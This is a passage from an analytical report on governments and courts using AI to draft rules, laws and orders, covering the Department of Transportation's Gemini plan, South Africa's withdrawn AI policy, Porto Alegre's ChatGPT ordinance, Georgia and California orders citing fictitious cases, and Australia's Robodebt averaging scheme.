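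More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and staff would do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public document in which an agency explains a planned rule. One employee said it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

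At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes". His target was 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, a process that can now take months or years. According to notes of the meeting, he also said "We want good enough" and that the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

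The 80–90% figure is a salesman's estimate, and nobody seems to have said what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the words, it could easily be true, since most of a notice of proposed rulemaking is explanation. The hard part of a rule on brake inspections is deciding how often to inspect the brakes, and that decision may take up only one line.

An employee who was there said the presenter described most of what goes into a rule's explanatory preamble as "word salad". But courts often uphold a rule because of its preamble.

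### Why an agency must give reasons

Congress can pass a law without explaining itself, but an agency generally has to justify its rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must normally publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. People whom the rule harms can then sue, and a court must set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and can connect that evidence to its decision.

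The Department of Transportation lost the best-known case on this point, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Its road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 the agency dropped the requirement, reasoning that carmakers would mostly choose belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court found that, even if detachable belts were useless, the agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. The Court sent the decision back for a proper explanation but did not order the agency to require airbags.

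Agencies also can't repair a rule by thinking of better reasons once someone sues. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

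Suppose an official wants to let lorry operators inspect their brakes half as often, and asks Gemini for a preamble. The model will give the usual reasons, such as that newer brakes are more reliable, that inspections are costly, and that the effect on safety will be small. These may be the official's own reasons, and they may be true, but nothing in the process ensures that anyone at the department compared failure rates before and after newer brakes came in. If nobody did, the preamble describes deliberation that never took place. An opponent can also find out in an afternoon if the model cited a study that does not exist.

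The risk is greatest for objections that nobody thought to raise. In *State Farm*, the agency lost because it had failed to discuss an alternative. A drafter who has spent months on a rule has probably argued with colleagues about the alternatives, but a model told to justify a decision tends to justify it. Ascher quotes the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He suggests asking the model for the strongest counterarguments first, and giving reviewers the prompts that produced its answer.

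A good reply to these objections is that staff lawyers, not the Secretary of Transportation, already write preambles. Courts ordinarily presume that officials have considered what they sign, and don't question them about how they read the file. If the responsible officials read a generated rationale, check it against the evidence and agree with it, it becomes the agency's reasoning, just as a junior lawyer's draft does. A court would then have little reason to object that AI wrote it.

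That reply depends on officials having time to do the reading, and the plan looks weak on this point. ProPublica reported that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. With a shorter timetable and fewer staff, officials have less time to check a generated rationale and make it the department's own. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The comparison is inexact, because Gemini writes much better than most interns but, unlike an intern, can't say where a number came from.

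A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that agencies and courts need at least some information on how a model was trained so that they can assess whether improper factors influenced it. It adds that the rules under which the government buys most commercial AI systems are badly suited to obtaining this information. But no one expects an agency to list everything its staff lawyers have read, and it is probably more useful for a court to ask whether the agency's stated reasons are sound and whether the agency really held them.

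### What the department has done since

The department's later public statements put more emphasis on using AI to read public comments than to write rules. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract. The department also has an internal AI policy, dated 26 August, which sets high-level requirements for staff use of AI (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

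Agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise comments, according to another post on Notice & Comment. On that view, AI mainly changes the scale and speed of work that agencies already delegate. Sorting comments seems safer than drafting, but it still carries legal risk, because an agency must answer every significant comment and a court can strike down a rule if the agency overlooks one. Somebody would have to read all the comments, perhaps 20,000 of them, to be sure that a summary left out nothing important. Ascher proposes a quicker test, in which the agency runs the model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compares its summary with the one that staff wrote at the time.

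It is not yet clear how courts will treat legal texts drafted with AI. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, former federal officials warn that judges may overturn agency actions that involved AI. At the time of ProPublica's report, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Opponents of such a rule can challenge the use of AI only if they know about it, so Ascher has suggested that the public ask agencies in comments whether and how they used AI. He concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use, but thinks they probably have to give a reasoned answer to comments that make a legal or policy case for disclosure.

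### South Africa's invented sources

South Africa's draft national AI policy got further than the bills in Washington, because the Cabinet, the country's highest executive body, approved it. The government published it in the official gazette on 10 April 2026. On 26 April Solly Malatsi, the minister for communications and digital technologies, withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that did not exist.

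Accounts differ slightly on how many sources were invented: six of the 67 references in one, and "at least 10%" in another. Six of 67 is just under 9%, and one more would bring the share to just over 10%.

It is also not certain that an LLM invented the references. Malatsi inferred from the errors that the use of AI was the "most plausible explanation". That inference is reasonable, because LLMs often invent references, whereas people who make honest mistakes in a bibliography usually get the year or the page wrong. But a count of the harm done by AI drafting should list this case as probable.

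The policy was a draft, so it had no legal effect, and its withdrawal took away nobody's rights. But the Cabinet had approved it, and a reader who sees that approval in the gazette will assume that someone has checked the sources. Ministers don't look up footnotes and aren't expected to. They rely on the department that sends them the document, whose staff may have relied on whoever compiled the reference list. Each approval made the draft look more reliable without adding a check of the references.

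Several of the policy's proposals may have been good despite the false references. But governments publish drafts so that the public can judge their case, and readers cannot judge a claim whose evidence does not exist. Finding the errors at the draft stage limited the damage. The minister could withdraw the draft after 16 days, whereas a legislature that finds invented evidence behind a statute usually has to pass another statute to undo it.

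### Porto Alegre's water meters

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a member of Porto Alegre's city council, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city from charging residents when thieves stole their water meters. He introduced the result without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously in October, and it took effect in November. Rosário then disclosed ChatGPT's role, and said the council would not have held a vote if he had done so earlier. The council's president at first called the episode a dangerous precedent, but later conceded that drafting with AI was likely to become common.

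None of this seems to have made the ordinance less valid. The council had the power to pass ordinances, it voted on this text, and the city published it. Brazilian law reserves certain kinds of bill to the executive, and courts can strike down a law that the wrong branch proposed. But that rule concerns who takes political responsibility for proposing a bill, and here Rosário did. Under that rule, it would make no difference whether he, an assistant, a water company's lawyer or a chatbot wrote the text.

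A councillor who voted without knowing something that mattered to him could fairly complain that Rosário was not candid. But undisclosed authorship is a weak legal argument for voiding the law, because it would also put many other laws in doubt. Legislators everywhere vote on texts whose real authors they can't name. Lobbyists write amendments, and states copy bills from one another.

Secrecy did have a drawback. Some councillors might have read the text more carefully if they had known its origin, and they are supposed to read carefully before adopting a law. They might also have rejected a sound proposal because AI wrote it, as Rosário feared. The Czech lawyers' decision to mark down a correct document because it was labelled "AI-generated" suggests that his fear was reasonable. In Porto Alegre the stakes were low and the idea was simple enough for anyone to judge from the text, but a 400-page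 tax bill would have higher stakes and be harder to judge.

The Porto Alegre case also shows why the origin of a text matters less for a statute than for an American regulation. The council did not have to prove that it had reasoned about the ordinance before passing it. If the Department of Transportation adopted an AI-written rule without anyone examining the reasons for it, a court could strike the rule down.

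### The case for drafting law with AI

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have defended the use of AI in lawmaking. They point out that people make drafting errors too, that elected representatives still decide what becomes law, and that AI can find loopholes that human drafters missed.

Experienced human drafters have made the same kinds of mistakes as LLMs, such as using a term too narrowly, with far more serious consequences. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which reformed American health insurance, offered tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State". The federal government ran the exchanges in many states, so on a literal reading millions of people there would have got no credit. The Supreme Court ruled in *King v. Burwell* (2015) that the credits were available in every state. It also noted that the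 Act contained three different sections numbered 1563.

Still, comparing error rates leaves out volume. House lawyers can repair bad bills from human drafters partly because a person can only write so many. A chatbot lets every office send in several a day. Even if each bill contained fewer mistakes than the average human draft, the total number of mistakes could rise, with no more lawyers to fix them.

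The argument from adoption is strong on legal force, as Porto Alegre shows, but weaker on quality. A vote makes a text binding whether or not the voters have understood it, so "humans still decide" is reassuring only to the extent that they know what they are deciding. Members of Congress did not read every page of long bills before 2022 either, as defenders can point out, but the system coped because someone on the staff usually had read them. Politico's sources complain that the staff may now know less as well.

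The case for using AI in drafting looks strongest for finding loopholes. A drafter can give a model a finished tax clause and ask how a company might use it to avoid tax. If the model describes a scheme, the drafter can check it against the clause. A false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out, and the drafter keeps control of the text. This meets Ascher's condition that checking an answer should take less effort than producing it, which a request for a whole bill often fails. The same ability will help people who want to exploit the clause, and a lobbyist can use it to design an amendment whose effect nobody notices. That seems a reason for drafters to search for loopholes first.

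AI can also help legislators who have little staff support. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses it for almost everything, including writing legislation. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* quotes the law professor Cary Coglianese, who says that an LLM can help people produce a first draft faster and compares it to a spell checker. State lawmakers also use AI transcripts of hearings to follow hundreds of bills across committees. Without a chatbot, a member like Hulse may have to use a lobbyist's draft or introduce no bill at all. A lobbyist's draft will probably contain fewer wrong citations, but it is written to serve a client.

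Legislatures with the least staff also have the fewest people to catch errors, so a part-time senator who writes a bill with Claude needs a good legislative lawyer to check it more than a House member with a large committee staff does. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI, according to the same newspaper.

Some offices have tried to get help from AI while limiting their dependence on it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as speeches. They have to take training, and her office makes unannounced spot checks. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could restore some of what Congress has lost if staff used it repeatedly while working out a policy, instead of once to produce a bill. Before anyone drafts a line, a staff member could use a model to work through Hussey's questions, such as who should get the money, whether it matters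 if they owe no tax, and whether the programme covers the District of Columbia. The lawyer who received the request would then know what the member of Congress wanted. Congressional offices could try this with the tools they already have, but busy staff would have to use AI for the slower work of thinking through a policy when it could write the bill in seconds.

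## Court orders that cited cases which did not exist

A trial judge can make a document binding by signing it, without the vote that a bill needs. In many American state courts, judges commonly rely on a lawyer for one of the parties to prepare their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* notes.

The judge hears the case, announces the result and asks one of the lawyers, usually the winner's, to write a draft called a proposed order. The judge may edit the draft before signing it, and the other side may get a chance to object to the wording. The judge's signature gives the draft its authority and makes it the court's order.

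Having the winning lawyer draft the order saves a busy judge time, and the lawyer already has the file. Even before LLMs, the practice had a weakness, since the winning lawyer is tempted to improve on the judge's reasons. A lawyer who uses an LLM can also put invented cases into a brief and then copy them into the order. The judge and the losing lawyer read the draft mainly to see whether it matches the ruling. Either may assume that someone else has looked up the cases, much as South Africa's Cabinet seems to have assumed that someone else had checked the sources in its AI policy.

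### *Shahid v. Esaam*

Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, described how a court order in a Georgia divorce came to cite cases that did not exist. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, meaning that he used a public notice instead of having the papers handed to her. A spouse may do this only after a reasonably diligent search has failed. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying she had moved to Texas after the couple separated and her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

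Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases that appear not to exist. The order denying Shahid's request then cited two of them. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI use in Georgia courts brings harsh consequences* (2025), Lynch had prepared that order, and a DeKalb County judge signed it in May 2024.

Shahid appealed. She argued that her husband's search had been inadequate and that the order was "void on its face" because it relied on two fictitious cases. Lynch's brief ignored the second argument. It dropped the two cases and offered four others on service by publication, of which two appear to be fictitious and two are irrelevant. The brief cited 15 cases, and the court's appendix lists 11 as bogus. Of those, seven do not exist and four are real but have nothing to do with the point Lynch cited them for. Lynch cited one of the four, a criminal appeal,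 for what a court must do when it has no trial transcript, but the court in that case had the transcript.

Lynch cited one of the seven invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal. Georgia's courts have held for more than 30 years that the statute Lynch relied on does not cover the cost of appeals. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow for a frivolous motion, and made the money payable to Shahid.

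The appeal court had no transcript of the hearing on Shahid's request. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, but the affected party can rebut this presumption. Shahid did so by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictitious. On 30 June 2025 the court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It did not undo the divorce. Nor did it decide whether Esaam had searched properly for his wife, because it could not meaningfully review an order with such a defect.

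### What the court could say about AI

The court could establish that the order named Lynch as its author and that her earlier response had cited the same two cases. It made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, because Georgia appeal courts correct legal errors and can't take new evidence. Watkins wrote that the court could "only speculate" that AI had prepared Lynch's brief.

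Watkins observed in a footnote that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, which he said was consistent with the use of a general-purpose LLM. He compared this with research in which older chatbots hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The similarity proves little, because the research measured how often chatbots answered questions wrongly, while the 73% is the share of bogus citations in one brief. The invented citations are better evidence of AI use, as they were in South Africa. The ruling did not depend on whether AI was used, and the order would have been just as defective if Lynch had made up the cases herself.

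*Payne v. State* (Justice Land, 2026) concerns Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes and had asked for a new trial. The order denying her request, written largely by a prosecutor, contained nine citations that were fictitious or did not support the point they were cited for. When the justices of the Georgia Supreme Court asked the prosecutor about them in March 2026, she said she did not believe they had been in her version, which had been "revised". Nine days later she acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI to draft the proposed order and the state's briefs, and that nobody had independently verified the citations.

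The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and vacated the order. It told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that AI may have helped write them.

A month later Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another such order, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that three suits by Black former principals alleged race discrimination, and that the appeal court held the school district immune from some of the claims. The principals' lawyer had drafted the order that the court overturned. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes the appeal court, which found "at least one hallucinated case", misquotations and a failure to follow binding Georgia precedent.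 The appeal court called counsel's submission of the order "troubling" and the trial court's failure to spot any of the errors "regrettable".

The invented case was probably the least important of those mistakes. Without it, the order would still have ignored binding precedent, and software that only checks whether cases exist would not have flagged it. But a judge who had tried to look up the invented case might have become suspicious of the rest of the order.

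### Two federal orders from July 2025

Two federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had drafted. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain. Neals (2025), who sits in New Jersey, and Wingate (2025), who sits in Mississippi, replied in letters that October.

| | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Refusal to dismiss investors' suit against CorMedix, a medical company (30 June 2025) | Temporary restraining order pausing a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools (20 July 2025) |
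| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, as a drafting assistant to synthesise public information on the docket |
| Other side complained | 22 July | 22 July |
| Judge withdrew or replaced it | 23 July | 23 July |
| What chambers changed | Put an existing ban on AI research and drafting in writing; strengthened its review of opinions | A second clerk reviews every draft; staff print all cited cases and attach them |

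The errors went beyond citations. Grassley (2025) noted that Neals's opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to their lawyers, they were not alleged to have made. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". In a suit about whether a company misled its investors, such a false quotation could affect the result. The opinion also stated that courts had refused to dismiss earlier suits that they had in fact dismissed. Grassley wrote that Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The order also cited a case that does not exist, according to Our Tupelo's *US Senate chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain*.

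The two judges gave nearly identical explanations. Each wrote that his chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including a citation check, and that this time an early draft went onto the docket without that review. Neither explained who had put it there or whether he had read it first. By their own accounts, each court issued an order before the judge's chambers had finished deciding what it should say.

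Of the two remedies, Wingate's seems more likely to work. Neals had already verbally banned AI for this purpose, and the intern used it anyway. A written ban is clearer, but somebody still has to notice violations. A complete ban would also be hard to apply because, as both judges pointed out, their citation-checking software contains AI. Wingate's rule exposes invented cases even if nobody suspects them, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It won't expose a misquotation unless the second clerk reads the printout.

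Both judges removed the faulty text from the public docket so that nobody would rely on it later. Grassley wanted the originals restored as a record of what the courts had done. He also complained that Neals's corrected opinion of 19 August, which reached the same result, did not mention the first one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote in the corrected opinion that mentioned it. Wingate refused the state's request to restore his original, although a copy remains attached to a motion in the case. Courts could meet both concerns by leaving a withdrawn order on the docket with every page marked "withdrawn".

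Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical", and explained in his letter that they came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning. That is hard to accept, because the order suspended a statute and misquoted it. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, vacated a later injunction in the same case and sent the case to a different judge, finding that an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial. The panel accused the district court, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to suit a policy agenda. Its complaint was therefore partly about bias, which a better citation check would not have fixed.

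### The dog and the forfeited complaint

The appeal courts set aside the faulty orders in the Georgia cases, but the California Court of Appeal let a faulty order stand in *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026).

Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article by a blogger and podcaster that described *Marriage of Twigg* as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision on the emotional well-being of people in custody disputes. The case does not exist, and the citation given for it belongs to a criminal appeal. Munoz's lawyer, a cousin working for free, cited *Twigg* in a letter, along with a second case that did not exist as cited. Munoz cited *Twigg* again in her sworn declaration, and Torres's lawyer answered the declaration without noticing that the case was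 fictitious.

Torres lost, and the court told his own lawyer to write the order. She included both cases as the court's reasons, and the court approved the draft as matching its oral ruling. Munoz's lawyer then relied on the two cases again on appeal. When Torres's side finally objected that the cases were invented, Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied a false decision date and two more false references. She later conceded that these may have come from AI.

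She eventually told the court that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were part of the official record. The fictitious citations had started with her own client, but once they appeared in a signed court order, she treated the court as a source for them.

The appeal court fined her $5,000. It also agreed with Torres that a judge abuses their discretion by relying in material part on fictional cases, even if real law might support the same result. But it held that he had forfeited the complaint (lost the right to raise it on appeal) because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. The order denying him time with Kyra therefore stands, even though it relies on two cases that the court knows are fictitious.

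Forfeiture is sensible because it makes parties speak up while the trial judge can still fix a mistake. Without it, a lawyer who noticed a fake case could keep quiet and raise it on appeal only if the client lost. Torres's position was also unusually weak, and the court stressed the "highly unusual circumstances". But it also cited cases in which a party forfeited a complaint merely by failing to object to an order's wording. A lawyer who reads the other side's draft and misses an invented case could face the same argument.

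### An order binds until a court sets it aside

A court order still binds people after someone discovers that its reasons are fictitious. The Supreme Court applied this rule harshly in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), when it upheld contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction against their march. The injunction was open to serious constitutional objections, but the Court held that the marchers should have asked a court to lift it before they marched. For the same reason, Mississippi officials who noticed the absent witnesses in Wingate's order on 21 July 2025 could not safely have enforced the state's law that afternoon. They had to ask him to correct the order, which they did the next day.

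Shahid's phrase "void on its face" suggests an exception for judgments that are void from the start, for instance because the court had no jurisdiction over the person. Watkins cited the Georgia statute that treats such judgments as nullities, but his court still vacated the order and sent the case back for a hearing. It did not hold that Shahid could have ignored the order.

So the person the order hurts has to notice the problem, raise it in time and in the right court, and live with the order until a judge acts. This took 23 days for the defendants in the CorMedix case, where the order only kept a lawsuit going. Shahid waited about 13 months for the appeal court to vacate an order that had shut her out of her own divorce case, and she won only another hearing. The order against Payne stood for nearly eight months, and she remained convicted after the court vacated it.

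### Rules for judges and their staff

On 31 July 2025 the federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff. The courts have not published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Under the guidance, users remain accountable for their work and should independently verify everything an AI tool produces. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but the guidance does not require disclosure.

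More guidance may follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A 24-member task force under Judge Sidney Thomas has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. However, Overley (2026) reported in November, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, that officials were close to shelving efforts to write formal federal rules on AI, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

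For now, much depends on the individual judge. In a survey of federal judges in Jaitley's *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), one in three permitted the use of AI in chambers and one in four had no official policy. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), which also reports that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that specifically required AI training for judges. New York seems to be an exception. Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes the interim policy that the state's court system adopted for all judges and staff in October 2025. The policy requires everyone to take an initial course, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. It also forbids them to put confidential information into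 AI programs that the court system does not manage.

Britain's senior judges similarly say that AI should support judicial decisions and not replace them, according to the summary in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). Such a principle would not have prevented any of the American orders, because in each case a human judge was supposed to be deciding and the problem was in what the judge's court issued.

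Rules about proposed orders address the problem more directly. In the dog case, the California court recommended that the state consider rules on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* show that eight days later the court added a reference to an existing California standard on judges' use of AI. In Fulton County, Georgia, Judge Emadi's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) covers citations in proposed orders as well as briefs, and also applies to people without lawyers. Another judge there, Ellerbe (2026), also requires a certification and warns that she will not accept mistakes, lack of technical expertise or shortage of time as excuses.

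A certificate gives lawyers a reason to check their citations and makes it easier to punish those who don't. But lawyers already had a duty to verify their citations, and the lawyers in these cases had broken it. The Georgia orders also require certification only from the people who submit drafts, not from the judge whose signature gives a draft legal force.

### Do opposing lawyers and appeals already catch these errors?

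There is a good case that losing parties catch these errors. Opposing lawyers spotted the errors in both federal orders, and each judge acted the day after the lawyers complained. Shahid found the two fake cases, and an appeal court vacated the order. A losing party has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* predicts that some judges will never add the necessary checks, and advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations because this costs less than an appeal.

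That is good advice for anyone with a lawyer and a legal database. But people without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the federal Ninth Circuit in 2025, according to InternetUA, and many of them would struggle to tell a case that does not exist from one they had failed to find. In a default judgment, there may be nobody on the other side. Lawyers miss things too, and Torres's side overlooked *Twigg* in the declaration, in the order and in its first attempt to revive his appeal.

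Nobody can say how often the safeguard fails, because the known cases are the ones in which it eventually worked. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Administrative Office keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions with hallucinations. Even if it did, the statistics would miss orders that nobody appeals. Invented cases can also come from judges, as well as from staff and opposing lawyers. Dechert reports that a state judge in Oklahoma has acknowledged using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two fictitious citations.

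Appeal is also a slow and expensive way to find out that a case does not exist. It is better to find out before the judge signs, when the order has not yet affected anyone. A court could require whoever drafts a proposed order to attach a copy of each case it cites, as Wingate's staff now do with their own drafts. This would have caught the two nonexistent cases cited in *Shahid*, and *Twigg* in the dog case. It would not stop a lawyer from misdescribing a real case, but the judge would at least have the text to check the description against.

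## Robodebt and the data mismatch treated as a debt

A judge signed each of the faulty American orders, even if nobody had looked up the cases they cited. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients without anyone establishing that they owed it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared annual tax records with the earnings people had declared while on benefits and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this happened. Robodebt ran on conventional software that applied fixed rules, not on a language model, and the rule that caused most of the trouble was a simple division.

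### From a tax record to a demand

Australian income support falls as a person's earnings rise, and under the Social Security Act it depends on the person's income in each fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their earnings every two weeks. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, but did not have to say when in the financial year the worker had earned it.

barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces the inquiry's overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services turned these two sets of records into debts:

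1. Software compared the employer's figure with the recipient's own declarations.
2. If the two did not match, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce a fortnight's benefit, the department assumed that it had paid too much. It raised a debt for the total and could add a 10% penalty.

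The department then deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors after former recipients who did not respond, and seized tax refunds.

Recipients had to disprove the result, which was hard. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had said people needed to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it and send them a bill.

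### An illustrative calculation

This example uses illustrative figures and simplified benefit rules. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then receives a benefit and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. A recipient may earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit goes down (the free area) and loses 60 cents of benefit for every dollar above that (the taper). The person truthfully declares zero earnings in each benefit fortnight, and the employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year.

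| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment per fortnight, on actual income | no benefit paid | A$0 |
| Overpayment per fortnight, on averaged income | no benefit paid | A$510 |

The A$510 is 60% of the A$850 by which the averaged income exceeds the free area. Over 13 fortnights it comes to A$6,630, or A$7,293 with the penalty, although the true debt is zero.

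Both records in this example are correct. The employer paid A$26,000, and the recipient earned nothing while on benefit. Someone who earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claimed the benefit for the same 13 and declared no income would produce the same two records, but would owe A$6,630. The software could not distinguish the two cases because they differ only in when the person earned the money, which an annual total doesn't show.

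People who move on and off benefits often show this pattern even when they report their income honestly. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the academic and tax years start and end at different times.

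### A reason to inquire

A mismatch was a good reason to ask questions, since some people with mismatched records would have under-reported their income, but it did not show that a particular person had. The scheme in effect skipped the determination, one of the four steps from a measurement to a change in someone's rights. The department went from the technical finding that two records differed to the legal effect that a person must pay, without finding out what that person had earned in the relevant fortnights.

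The software also had bugs, such as sometimes failing to match two versions of an employer's name and counting the same earnings twice. Fixing every bug would not have changed the A$6,630 in the example.

The statute required more than a data mismatch to create a debt. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the relevant sections for a test case discussed below. A benefit payment becomes a debt to the government "if, and only if" a provision of the Act expressly makes it one, and the provision the department relied on applied only where the person had not been entitled to the payment. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income. The department did not have to guess that income, because it had legal powers to get payroll details from employers.

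The best argument for the department is that it gave people a chance to explain. A recipient knows more about an old job than the government does, and if someone ignores a letter, the government has to do something. The law often puts the burden on the person with the information, and it can do so through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the affected party shows otherwise. Parliament could have enacted such a presumption for averaged income but had not, and the department had no power to create one by letter.

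A person's failure to reply was also very weak evidence of a debt. The department wrote to former recipients at whatever address it had on file, sometimes years after they had left the benefit. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. A report extract in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* concludes that about 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

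### Deanna Amato's tax refund

In 2012 Deanna Amato worked at a café and for a few months received Austudy, a benefit for students. In March 2018 the department demanded A$3,215.38 from her, including a penalty of A$291.10. It had averaged her café pay over the financial year and used that average instead of the earnings she had reported. The alleged overpayment of A$2,924.28 was more than the A$2,882.20 of Austudy she had received for the period, because the calculation included a fortnight when she wasn't on the benefit.

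The letters had gone to an old address, and Amato had not answered the department's calls. In September 2018 the department took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she found out the following January. After she complained, an officer carried out a "quality compliance check", removed the extra fortnight, slightly reduced the penalty and left the rest of the averaged debt in place. The officer reviewing her file checked the dates and the arithmetic, but did not ask whether Amato had earned the money when the calculation assumed she had.

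The department used its powers to ask Amato's employer for records only after she sued. In August 2019 it concluded that she owed nothing and repaid the refund. The following month the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

The government conceded the case on 25 November, the week before the hearing. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, the government admitted that it had acted unlawfully in raising the debt from averaged data, adding the penalty and taking the refund. It also agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. Two days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the key phrase, which describes the conclusion that a debt had arisen as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

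Because both sides agreed, no judge had to hear a defence of averaging. Carney (2019) wrote in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* that legal experts had explained three years earlier why the scheme was wrong in law and mathematics.

### Legal advice that Cabinet did not see

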